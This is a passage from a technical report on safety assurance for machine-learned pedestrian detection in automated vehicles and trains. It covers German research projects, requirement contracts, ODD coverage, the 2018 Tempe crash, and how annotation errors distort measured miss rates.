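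Nagel also describes Valeo's attempt to use Dempster-Shafer theory to combine several pieces of evidence about robustness. The theory lets an assessor assign some belief to a claim and some to its negation, and leave the rest uncommitted. Suppose a test with simulated rain justifies a belief of 0.6 that the detector is robust and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while a test with recorded rain justifies 0.5 and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The combined belief is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

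The formula assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If both tests rely on the same faulty annotations, 0.8 is too high. Assessors also have to choose the 0.6 and the 0.5 themselves, because the theory does not provide them. The method's main benefit may be that assessors have to state how much they do not know.

### What the project claimed and conceded

Before the project's final event on 23 June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had created "an industry consensus" on a method for building safety arguments from evidence. Blank, Hüger and colleagues still describe this consensus as a goal in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, published on 8 July 2022, although they may have written the article earlier. The claim is credible for the companies that developed the method together, but it does not show that an approval authority would accept the resulting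 argument. Fraunhofer IAIS lists no approval authority or technical inspection body among the project's partners.

Project members thought it possible to construct a convincing assurance case for a learned perception function if the system design explicitly acknowledges the network's insufficiencies and engineers can determine the residual failures with sufficient confidence. This requires a definition of acceptable residual risk that is socially accepted and has a legal basis, which they called an open challenge. Without that definition, a developer can measure how often the detector fails but cannot conclude that the failure rate is low enough.

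Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* acknowledges that the networks of the time did not meet usual safety expectations, such as a detection rate above 99%. It suggests restricting the claim, for example to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, between 3 and 50 metres away and less than half hidden. A narrower sub-claim is easier to support, but the vehicle must still deal with people it excludes. A child who steps out from behind a parked car, for example, may be mostly hidden until the last moment, and the vehicle has to allow for this, perhaps by driving more slowly past parked cars.

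The division of work between projects also contributed to the gap. Nagel explains that KI Absicherung dealt with individual AI functions, while a parallel group of projects, VVM, defined validation criteria for the whole chain of functions in an automated vehicle. He expected combining the two to bring a considerable advance. A detector's permitted error rate depends on this combination, and BMW's engineers were still criticising its absence from the standards in 2025.

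### What became public

The partners' contract set several levels of confidentiality, so that companies could restrict the use of some results and share others with outsiders. According to Nagel, the project defined 147 results, including 81 documents, 31 pieces of software and 11 neural networks. Partners exchanged these within the consortium, bundled them and decided who would receive each bundle.

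The published material includes conference papers, a survey of mechanisms, talks and the final reports of individual partners. It explains the method well, and Valeo's report gives an overview of the safety argument at the level of the AI component. However, each final report covers only one partner's share of the work. *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022), the University of Wuppertal's report from November 2022, entered the open repository of TIB, a German research library, only in March 2026. An outsider checking a particular GSN node has to piece the argument together from such reports, and may not get access to the network or the test data behind it.

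### safe.trAIn sets a target

The safe.trAIn project applied similar ideas to driverless regional trains, which have to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß. Unlike KI Absicherung, safe.trAIn stated a numerical safety target for the perception system.

In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) starts from the principle that the system should be as good overall as a human driver. Since regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the project counts failures per encounter rather than per hour. It aims for a probability of failure on demand of about 1%, based on an earlier risk study and further analysis. This probability equals one minus the recall, so the system could miss two obstacles in 200 test scenarios with one obstacle each. Zeller does not report an achieved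 value.

A target for trains does not carry over to cars. In an example from Krook and colleagues, the limit is one collision in 100,000 incidents with pedestrians. This is a thousand times stricter than the train target, though it applies to the whole vehicle and not to perception alone.

safe.trAIn also extended the catalogue of safety concerns. Zeller lists 22, including untrustworthy data sources and the gap between synthetic and real images. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, developed the accompanying method. Engineers select the relevant concerns, break each one down for the application, and write verifiable requirements that define when the concern counts as absent. They then apply metrics and countermeasures throughout development and operation. Setting the requirement first would prevent the mistake in the rain example, because a miss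 rate of 12% would fail a limit of 5% regardless of the improvement. The limit itself still needs a justification. Zeller acknowledges that no standard contains a generally accepted recipe for getting from machine-learning metrics to a safety requirement, and asks of such metrics, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

The safety case has five pillars: development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. The project wanted strengths in one pillar to compensate for weaknesses in another. For redundancy, a conventional obstacle detector works alongside the learned ones. To understand the system's behavior, the team tested whether a network had learned concepts that people use, such as a vehicle or a person on the rails. These two concepts received identical scores for the class "obstacle", and Zeller infers that the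 network responds to the context they share. This is a serious defeater, because a network that relies on context might miss a person in an unusual place. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting these scores, so the test is better at raising doubts than at establishing a sub-claim.

The partners included an assessment company, TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, which submitted its own final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig and Walter, 2025). Early contact with assessors can keep developers from collecting evidence that assessors would later reject, but an assessor who helped shape a method is no longer a fully independent judge of it.

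### Safe AI Engineering returns to pedestrians

Safe AI Engineering, KI Absicherung's successor for cars, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes three increasingly complex use cases, all based on pedestrian detection. The partners develop their method on these cases and evaluate it in several rounds. They include TÜV AI.Lab, the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, and Mercedes-Benz, which did not take part in KI Absicherung.

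The project covers the whole life of an AI function, from planning to monitoring in operation, and integrates ISO/PAS 8800. Fraunhofer IKS is writing the safety requirements as contracts, as KI Absicherung did, and wants to calculate how far the evidence fulfils each contract and how much confidence the argument deserves. This would address the question that reviewers had to judge for themselves under the four categories of evidence. A high degree of fulfilment would still need careful interpretation, because a detector that fulfils its contract for 99% of pedestrians could be unacceptable if the remaining 1% were mostly children close to the car.

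IAA Transportation's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* invited specialists to see the latest findings in Hannover on 16 September 2026. The invitation includes the question of whether the field is ready for safe AI in real-world use, but no results.

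## Writing the requirement: what must be detected, where and how well

The requirement "detect pedestrians" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whether a cyclist counts, how far away the person may be, or how many frames the detector may miss. Engineers have to decide these points before they collect data or run tests, and almost every choice excludes some people from the assurance case's claim.

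In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) call the underlying difficulty the semantic gap, meaning that the normal conditions for fully specifying what a system should do are absent. People expect an automated car to take care around pedestrians, but much of that expectation is unwritten. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow, without needing a specific rule to do so. Burton and colleagues also describe related gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability. If nobody wrote down that the car must expect people to cross between junctions, it is harder to say who is responsible for the omission.

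### A contract for a pedestrian detector

A safety contract, the format KI Absicherung chose for its requirements, narrows the gap for one component. Contracts can fit together, so that the image quality guaranteed for the camera becomes an assumption of the detector. In 2022, members of the project published an example, which they describe as not necessarily complete. It turns the limits on size, distance and occlusion that Fraunhofer also suggests into contract terms:

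- **Input domain:** all urban situations in which pedestrians could be within range of the vehicle's sensors.
- **Assumptions:** safety-relevant pedestrians are 50 to 250 centimetres in size and 3 to 50 metres away.
- **Guarantees:** in each frame, the box is within 20 centimetres of the ground truth, the detector finds the pedestrian whenever other objects hide less than half of them, and its confidence is at least 70%.

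The contract also depends on a camera signal of known quality and on a later component that checks the detections over time and against radar and LiDAR.

If "size" means height, a detector that fails to detect a person lying on the road still meets its contract. A reviewer should then ask which other component guarantees that the car stops.

Testing the 20-centimetre limit requires care because the detector draws its boxes in pixels. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, 20 centimetres correspond to about 74 pixels at 3 metres but only 4 pixels at 50 metres. The usual overlap test, which requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5, cannot replace a check in centimetres because it can reject permitted boxes and accept boxes that violate the contract. If a box for a person 50 centimetres wide is 20 centimetres too far to one side, the intersection over union is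 30/70, or 0.43, and the test counts a permitted box as a miss. The box for someone pushing a bicycle might be 170 centimetres wide, so an error of 50 centimetres gives 120/220, or 0.55, and the test accepts the box even though the error exceeds the limit.

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) addresses this mismatch by tying the measure of imprecise localisation to the safety goal. It adds a conservative processing step after non-maximum suppression and translates the argument for that step's effectiveness into formal proof obligations. For example, a step that enlarged every box by 20 centimetres on each side would still enclose a person whose box was off by 20 centimetres, but it would also mark some free road as occupied.

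The KI Absicherung members suggest, as an example of an acceptance criterion, a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, with the remaining errors distributed equally across all scenarios. The rate is the share of inputs for which the detector is correct and its confidence exceeds a threshold such as 70%. Requiring an equal distribution of errors keeps a good average from hiding failures in one scenario, such as dusk. The members do not derive the 95% from a tolerable accident rate.

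### From "stop at the crossing" to 50 centimetres

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, trace a requirement from the vehicle down to the training images. Their automated car, the "ego" vehicle, drives through British towns in daylight with a stereo camera that takes 30 images per second. The requirement for the whole vehicle is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." They derive these requirements (RQ) for the detector:

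- RQ1: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position.
- RQ1.1: in a video sequence, the detector misses an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames.
- RQ1.2: the reported position is within 50 centimetres of the actual one.
- RQ2: the detector performs as required in all situations within the ODD.
- RQ3: it also does so when defined component failures occur, such as a scratched lens.

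Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, and assume that comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres, half the stated distance. The other 25 metres would give the system 1.5 seconds to react, so the figure may well be sensible, but it does not follow from the published reasoning.

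The definition of "close to" the crossing has a more serious flaw. The scenario treats anyone within 1 metre as about to cross, and anyone further away as not intending to cross before the car arrives. At 60 km/h, the car covers 50 metres in three seconds, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres. Someone who starts 4 metres from the crossing when the car is 50 metres away can therefore reach it before the car does. But they come within 1 metre of it only when the car is about 14 metres away, which is too close for the car to stop at the assumed braking rate.

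RQ1.1 applies to a sequence of frames because the car's computing power is limited and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. But a tester who averages over one second could accept six consecutive misses, during which the car travels 3.3 metres. "At most one miss in any five consecutive frames" would fit these reasons better.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a more exact way to write such limits. They define patterns of errors over a whole drive, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames, and pair each pattern with a traffic scenario in which it would cause a crash. They call the crossing example compelling but object that it gives no general method for connecting vehicle requirements with component requirements. The 50-centimetre limit illustrates their objection. Gauerhof and colleagues support it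 only with an assessment that it leaves enough margin, while the KI Absicherung contract sets the limit at 20 centimetres. Both limits could be right for their own systems, but neither group published a calculation.

### Requirements on the data

Gauerhof and colleagues next derive 14 requirements on the data, RQ4 to RQ17, which they group under four properties. They compare these requirements with JAAD, a public set of street videos.

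| Property | Example of a requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings of types found on UK roads | Recordings from North America and Eastern Europe, without the UK's pelican crossings |
| Complete | A sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
| Accurate | Correct labels for all pedestrians, in boxes at most 10% too large | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
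| Balanced | Comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature | Little information on the number of samples per feature |

They also found no people with disabilities, no umbrellas, no running pedestrians and no fog in JAAD, and concluded that the dataset was insufficient for their scenario. The list of gaps is useful because a developer can compile it before training a model. But all five completeness requirements require a "sufficient" range without defining how much is sufficient. A tester would need minimum counts or a statistical argument.

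Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD and measured a miss rate of 29%, averaged over several confidence thresholds, for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. A pixel limit excludes shorter people at closer distances. With the 60-degree view assumed above, a 1.7-metre adult falls below 50 pixels at about 38 metres and a 1-metre child at about 22 metres. The measurement may therefore leave out everyone at the distance RQ1 specifies.

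Occlusion causes a similar problem. The detector missed 8% of unobscured pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, 16% of those who were 25% to 75% hidden, and 26% of those who were more than 75% hidden. The KI Absicherung contract sets its limit at 50% occlusion, which falls inside the middle band, so results grouped this way cannot be used to check whether a detector meets the contract. The labels have to record occlusion at least as finely as the requirement specifies it.

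*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presents AMLAS, a general method from the University of York group. The crossing example follows an earlier process from the same group.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

RQ6 specifies pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads". JAAD contains children and a man with a buggy, but annotators have to decide the difficult cases themselves. A definition based on what the car must avoid hitting, such as "any person on or near the road who is not inside a vehicle", would be easier to apply. Even then, whoever writes the requirement has to record some decisions in it.

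| Case | Possible decision | Consequence for data and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Include, or give cyclists a class of their own | Annotators need one rule for people riding bicycles and another for people pushing them |
| Wheelchair user | Include | Limits on height and box shape must allow for a seated person |
| Person in a costume | Include, even if no face or limbs are visible | No dataset can contain every costume, so the car also needs a response to unknown obstacles |
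| Reflection in a shop window | Exclude | A box on the reflection counts as false, and the real person needs a separate detection |

A separate class for cyclists is reasonable if the car reacts properly to both classes. It becomes dangerous if the detector switches between the classes and the software predicts a different path for each.

### Describing the ODD so that someone can check coverage

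Gauerhof and colleagues take their definition of the ODD from SAE standard J3016, which covers the environment, geography, time of day, and features of the traffic and road. Their own ODD is UK roads, daylight and variable weather. "Variable weather" is too vague for anyone to check whether a dataset covers it. For example, they list the lack of fog in the JAAD dataset as a gap because fog is part of the ODD, but their short description of the ODD doesn't mention fog.

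A checkable description needs attributes with defined levels, such as rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour divided into three levels. Requiring every combination of levels quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins's traffic-sign example has six attributes and 1,728 combinations. A weaker requirement is to cover every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with glare. Hawkins's example has 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. However, covering only pairs could miss an error that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as dusk, rain and a dark coat.

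RQ2 is limited to the ODD because the car is supposed to switch to a safe or manual mode outside it, so the car also has to recognise when it leaves the ODD. Members of KI Absicherung suggest using maps to check the location and a rain sensor to check the weather. A condition that no sensor can recognise is therefore a poor way to limit the ODD, even if it makes the dataset easier to collect.

### The Tempe crash

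On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she was pushing a bicycle across a road about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Uber had restricted testing by route, road type, speed and weather, but not by lighting. The crash happened inside the operational design domain (ODD), because the car was on a mapped route and a dry road, within its speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

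The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated several times between unknown object and vehicle, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash.

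The prediction software assigned typical goals, such as following a lane, to the objects it classified, but assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier NTSB report as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's full report states more precisely that the software could predict that someone would cross between junctions if it continually classified them as a pedestrian. In the published timeline, it never classified Herzberg as one. In contract terms, the prediction software assumed a stable classification that the perception software did not guarantee. A requirement that covered only whether the sensors detected an object would have missed this mismatch.

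A count of people using the road might have helped Uber foresee the behaviour more than accident records would have. Members of KI Absicherung name accident statistics as one source of requirements, but ten years of records for this stretch of road contained no pedestrian injuries or deaths. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 150 metres of the road, which had no pavement, though a nearby musical event may have raised the number. The central reservation also had brick paving that looked like a path, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing.

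Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking early enough to prevent the collision. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this gap, but little evidence of how the software handles behaviour nobody has considered. To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues explicitly assumed, two years after the crash, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. In an assurance case for a real car, the Tempe crash would be a defeater for that assumption.

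### What a reviewer could accept

A reviewer can verify traceability by reading the documents. In the crossing example, Gauerhof and colleagues justify each data requirement by linking it to the detector's task or the ODD. Traceability alone does not show that the lower-level requirements are enough to satisfy the higher-level one.

Consistency is also achievable, and Gauerhof and colleagues point out that software can check some of it if engineers write the requirements as formal contracts. The crossing example is not yet consistent, because its braking figures do not match and its 1-metre limit conflicts with ordinary walking speed. Its developers could correct both problems without collecting any images.

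Showing that the requirement and the description of the ODD are complete remains an open problem. A reviewer can compare a list of pedestrian behaviours with accident records, street observations and other projects' lists, but no complete list exists to check it against. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before the assurance of autonomous AI systems matches that of conventional safety-critical systems. Until then, the developer can record incompleteness as a residual doubt, add new behaviours as they are discovered, and require the car to brake for an obstacle in its path even when the software cannot classify it.

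## Annotation errors and ambiguous ground truth

Once engineers have decided who counts as a pedestrian, annotators apply that definition to every test image. If they overlook a person, the perception system's failure to detect that person will not be counted as a miss. The example argument for emergency braking therefore needed assumption A1, that the annotations are correct. Researchers who relabelled public driving datasets have found that A1 is false for those datasets, in one case by a wide margin.

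### How annotators label pedestrians, and what goes wrong

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes, in a series of short tasks. Three annotators in turn put a point on anything that might belong to a class, each adding what earlier annotators had missed. Two annotators then drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object. Eleven people voted on the class of each box, ambiguous boxes received more votes, and experts removed duplicates. On KITTI, a box took each annotator about 7 seconds, and eleven votes took about 18 seconds in total.

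Annotation can go wrong in several ways, with different effects on the measured miss rate.

| Fault | Example | Effect on the measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | A man in the shade has no box | Too low if the detector also misses him |
| Box without a pedestrian | A box around a statue | Too high if the detector rightly ignores it |
| Loose box | A wide margin around the person | Too high if a tight detection fails the overlap test |
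| Wrong class | A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist | Too low if the detector misses her |
| Ignore region | A distant pavement marked "don't care" | Too low if the detector misses people there |
| Crowd label | One box around ten people at a bus stop | Too low if the detector misses some of them |

Loose boxes matter most for distant people. If someone is 12 pixels wide and 30 tall, a margin of 5 pixels on every side makes the annotated box 22 × 40 = 880 pixels. A perfectly tight detection covers 360 of them, so the intersection over union is 0.41 and the detection counts as a miss. Heavy occlusion can make two accurate boxes fail to match. If a parked car hides the lower 60% of a person, a box around the visible part covers only 40% of a full-body box.

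Some labeling differences between datasets are conventions, which become errors only when a developer mixes the data. Waymo's boxes leave out large objects that pedestrians carry (*ParisLuco3D*, 2023). Waymo also labels a cyclist only if someone is riding the bicycle, while nuScenes has a bicycle class that includes parked bicycles (*MS3D++*, 2023).

### Error and ambiguity

A label is wrong if there is a right answer and the annotator did not give it, for instance by overlooking a clearly visible woman beside a van. A case is ambiguous if careful annotators who know the guideline still disagree. They may be unable to tell whether a grey shape 60 metres away is a person or a post, or the guideline may not specify whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian. Annotators can reduce errors by taking more care, but resolving ambiguity takes more information, such as a later frame taken closer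 to the shape, or a decision by whoever writes the guideline.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One recalled that guidelines did not strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Another objected to guidelines of 140 pages. Annotators often did not know what the data was for, and one interviewee said they could do better if they knew. The interviews explain well how bad labels arise but give no error rates, and several of the study's 18 "error types" are causes of errors, such as ambiguous instructions. An earlier interview study, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), criticised the industry for prioritising precision and quantity over consistency.

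Votes from many annotators can show how much they disagree. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) asked eleven people whether each box in KITTI contained a real human and eleven people what the human was doing. They multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing" to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian. If ten of eleven see a human and eight of eleven see someone on foot, the probability is 0.91 × 0.73 = 0.66, so the box counts as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

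### What label errors do to a measured miss rate

Let m be the detector's miss rate on labelled pedestrians, q its miss rate on unlabelled ones, and u the share of real pedestrians without a label. If the existing labels are correct, the true miss rate is (1 − u) × m + u × q. The test measures m but provides no information about q.

Suppose the annotators labelled 10,000 pedestrians and the detector missed 100 of them, so the measured miss rate m is 1%. If 2% of real pedestrians have no label, the 10,000 are 98% of a total of 10,204, which leaves 204 unlabelled. If the detector found all 204, its true miss rate is 100/10,204, or 0.98%. If it missed them all, the rate is 304/10,204, or 2.98%.

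q may be higher than m, because people who are small, dark or half hidden are hard for both annotators and detectors to spot. A detector trained on labels with the same gaps may also have learned to treat such people as background. If the detector misses half of the 204, the true rate is 1.98%, almost twice the measured one.

Wrong boxes can instead raise the measured miss rate. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 boxes contain no pedestrian and the detector correctly reports nothing there. Half of its 100 recorded misses are then not real misses. Together with the unlabelled people, this widens the possible range for the true rate to between 0.49% and 2.98%.

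A developer therefore cannot use these labels to support a limit of 0.1%. Even if the detector found every labelled pedestrian, its true miss rate could be as high as 2%. It would meet the limit only if it missed no more than 5% of the unlabelled people, which the test cannot measure. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% might also fail the test, because the 50 wrong boxes alone could produce a measured rate of 0.5%. Adding images does not help if the same annotation process leaves 2% of their pedestrians unlabelled.

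### Missing pedestrians in KITTI and Cityscapes

The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues covers 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian boxes. Three annotators searched each image by drawing boxes, and three others searched it by placing points. Each box then went to a vote. The number of errors depends heavily on which pedestrians the comparison includes.

| Pedestrians included | No original box | Badly fitting box |
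|---|---|---|
| All, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 179 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.5 | 228 | 156 |
| The same, but probability at least 0.8 | 97 | 109 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.8 | 42 | 87 |

The second row has 228 pedestrians without a box. The votes were clear for 97 of them and left some doubt about the other 131. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, which corresponds to the third row. The same formula gives 13% for the fourth row, so "at least" is slightly too strong.

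Even the 42 people in the fourth row are too many for a strict safety claim. Adding them to the original boxes gives 938 pedestrians, of whom they make up about 4.5%. With a measured miss rate of 1%, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. Some of them are also close enough to matter. With the 60-degree camera assumed for the crossing example, a 1.7-metre adult is 40 pixels tall at 47 metres.

In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues extended the work to all classes. The number of pedestrian boxes in KITTI rose from 4,487 to 7,381, partly because the new annotators also labelled the "don't care" regions. The number of labelled persons in Cityscapes rose by only 1.2%, but for most of those images the annotators saw the old boxes and just added to them. The datasets differ so much that a developer cannot use one dataset's error rate for another.

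The relabelled data has gaps too. Experts who reviewed samples for objects of any class and size found that the new labels still missed 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes, down from 41.5% and 11.1% in the original labels. The 2025 study estimated that its new labels missed only about 0.5% of pedestrians, but it checked only 200 images with roughly one pedestrian each, so the estimate rests on one or two missed people.

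*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a smaller check, in which reviewers manually corrected the labels in 97 KITTI images and found few missing pedestrians. They added 430 boxes, 425 of them for cars, and adjusted 42 pedestrian boxes. They also removed 41 of the 566 original labels as wrong or ambiguous, so labels without a valid object do occur in practice.

With the new labels, the average precision of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3%. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not fine-tuned on those original labels, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because the new labels included objects it had detected but the original labels had missed. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO overtook RT-DETR-L.

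### Is disagreement a ceiling on performance?

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) argue in *Label Convergence* that contradictory labels limit the score any detector can reach. They took 5,000 images, each labelled independently by two annotators, from LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects. They treated one annotator's boxes as predictions and the other's as ground truth, swapped the roles at random, and computed the mean average precision on 1,000 random subsets. The score was between 62.6% and 67.5% for 95% of the subsets. The best detector they evaluated scored 66.8%, so they conclude that label quality now limits measured progress on LVIS.

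The comparison is a useful warning, but it does not give a strict upper bound. Suppose two annotators each overlook 10% of pedestrians independently and make no other mistakes. Each finds only 90% of the pedestrians the other labelled, while a perfect detector finds 100%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst accept that a detector could exceed their limit by learning the convention most annotators follow. Such a detector would be a problem for a safety argument, because its score would partly measure how well it imitates the annotators' habits.

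### Remedies and their limits

*MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of vulnerable road users, measures agreement among three annotators who independently labeled 258 images. It matches boxes with an intersection over union above 0.5, averages their overlap and compares the class labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If nine in ten people are pedestrians and one in ten is a rider, two annotators who guess in those proportions agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

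The average overlap excludes any person whom only one annotator found, so it can be very high on a dataset with many missing boxes. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) also argues that a hard threshold hides how severe a disagreement is, because boxes that narrowly fail to match count the same as boxes far apart.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that Waymo's annotators labelled camera images and LiDAR data separately. Comparing two such sets gives an estimate of how many people both teams missed. Suppose the camera team finds 9,800 pedestrians, the LiDAR team finds 9,500, and 9,400 are in both sets. If the teams' errors are independent, the true total is about 9,800 × 9,500/9,400 = 9,904. The teams found 9,900 between them, so both missed about four people.

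Independence is an optimistic assumption here. LiDAR can reveal someone in a dark coat at night, but a van that blocks the camera's view usually blocks a nearby LiDAR's too. The sensors also need accurate alignment in time and space. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues found that LiDAR labels projected onto images sometimes failed to capture the object.

Reviewing existing boxes cannot reveal people who have none, but inspecting a detector's false detections can. *FishEye8K* (2023), which presents a traffic dataset, reports finding numerous missing labels this way. Software can rank such candidates for review, but tests on artificial errors overstate how well it works. In *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), a method found nearly 80% of boxes with artificial errors, not counting missing boxes. The best method Penquitt and colleagues tested on real errors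 in 2026 simply ranked unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. On KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its proposals were correct. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%.

Many annotation errors can remain even when most proposed errors are real. With *LMD* (2023), a method for LiDAR data, 92 or 97 of 100 reviewed proposals on KITTI were real errors, depending on the detector, compared with 20 or 27 of 100 random proposals. Only four or seven of the method's proposals concerned pedestrians.

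Developers should not correct a test set using only the detector they intend to test. Suppose the detector finds 150 of the 204 unlabelled people in the earlier example and misses the other 54. A reviewer who checks its unmatched boxes adds the 150 to the labels. The measured miss rate then falls from 1% to 0.99% (100/10,150). The true rate is higher, at 1.5% (154/10,204), because it includes the 54 people who are still unlabelled.

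People reviewing the proposals can also miss errors or add new ones. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had approved automatic labels without properly checking them. In the 2025 KITTI study, the cheapest way of checking boxes, a single question answered by eleven people, introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality correction added more errors than it removed.

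Developers can keep the distribution of annotators' votes for each box instead of reducing it to a single class. They could then count every disputed box as a pedestrian when calculating the miss rate and leave disputed boxes out when calculating the false-detection rate. This approach is cautious, and comparing the results with and without disputed boxes shows how much the ambiguity matters. But people vote only on boxes that have already been drawn, and eleven people looking at the same dark image may all be wrong. The votes in the 2026 datasets also do not cover uncertainty about a box's position.

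In simulation, people are not left unlabelled by mistake, because the simulator generates the labels along with the images, but a developer must then show that the results also hold on real roads.

### The defeater and its answer in GSN

In the example argument, goal G2 allows the detector to miss at most one in a thousand pedestrians in the braking zone, and A1 is attached to it. A reviewer could challenge A1, and the developer could replace it with two goals under G2. The figures are again invented:

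- D1, a defeater with a dashed arrow to A1: "Unless annotators left pedestrians in the braking zone without a box, and the detector misses them too."
- G5, a new goal under G2: "At most 0.05% of pedestrians in the braking zone have no box."
- C2, a context attached to G5: the definition of a pedestrian and the annotation guideline, which allows no ignore regions or crowd labels in the braking zone.
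- Sn2, a solution under G5: an audit in which people who see neither the labels nor the detector's output relabel a random sample of the test images, using LiDAR data and neighbouring frames.
- A2, an assumption attached to G5: "The auditors find every pedestrian in the sample."
- G6, a new goal under G2: "The detector misses at most 0.05% of labelled pedestrians, with every disputed case counted as a pedestrian."

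Even if the detector misses every pedestrian without a box, the two shares add up to no more than G2's limit of 0.1%. For 95% confidence in G5, auditors would need to check about 6,000 pedestrians and find none without a box. They would also have to check for boxes that are loose or contain no pedestrian, because these can distort the test of G6.

G5 can be discharged under assumption A2 if the audit succeeds. The short braking zone makes this easier, because an adult 22 metres away is about 86 pixels tall with the assumed camera. Published relabelling studies report error rates far above 0.05%, although they also count much smaller and more distant objects. G5 remains open for a developer who uses a public dataset without auditing its labels. A looser limit, such as a 5% miss rate for clearly visible people nearby, would be much easier to support.

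Records of the annotation process are not enough to establish G5. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* suggests that a verifiable requirement could specify quality controls for labelling. A reviewer can easily confirm that two people checked every image, but both may have overlooked the same pedestrian. Until an audit measures how often that happens, the developer should restrict G2 to labelled pedestrians, which leaves the top goal, G1, open.

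## Using synthetic images and simulation as evidence

A renderer computes an image and its labels from a 3D model of a street. The main doubt is whether a detector reacts to such an image as it would to a real one.

### Training, testing and closed-loop simulation

Developers use synthetic data to train a detector, to test it, or to test a whole simulated car, and each use needs a different argument.

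Developers can largely leave the realism of synthetic images out of an argument about training data, because they test the finished network on real images, where the effects of bad training data show up as missed detections. But they often add synthetic images of a situation, such as a child running out between parked cars, because real ones are scarce. The real test set then also contains few such images, so developers can't use it to tell whether the synthetic ones helped.

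If the developer tests the detector on synthetic images, the argument needs a transfer claim, which is the claim that the results also hold for real images.

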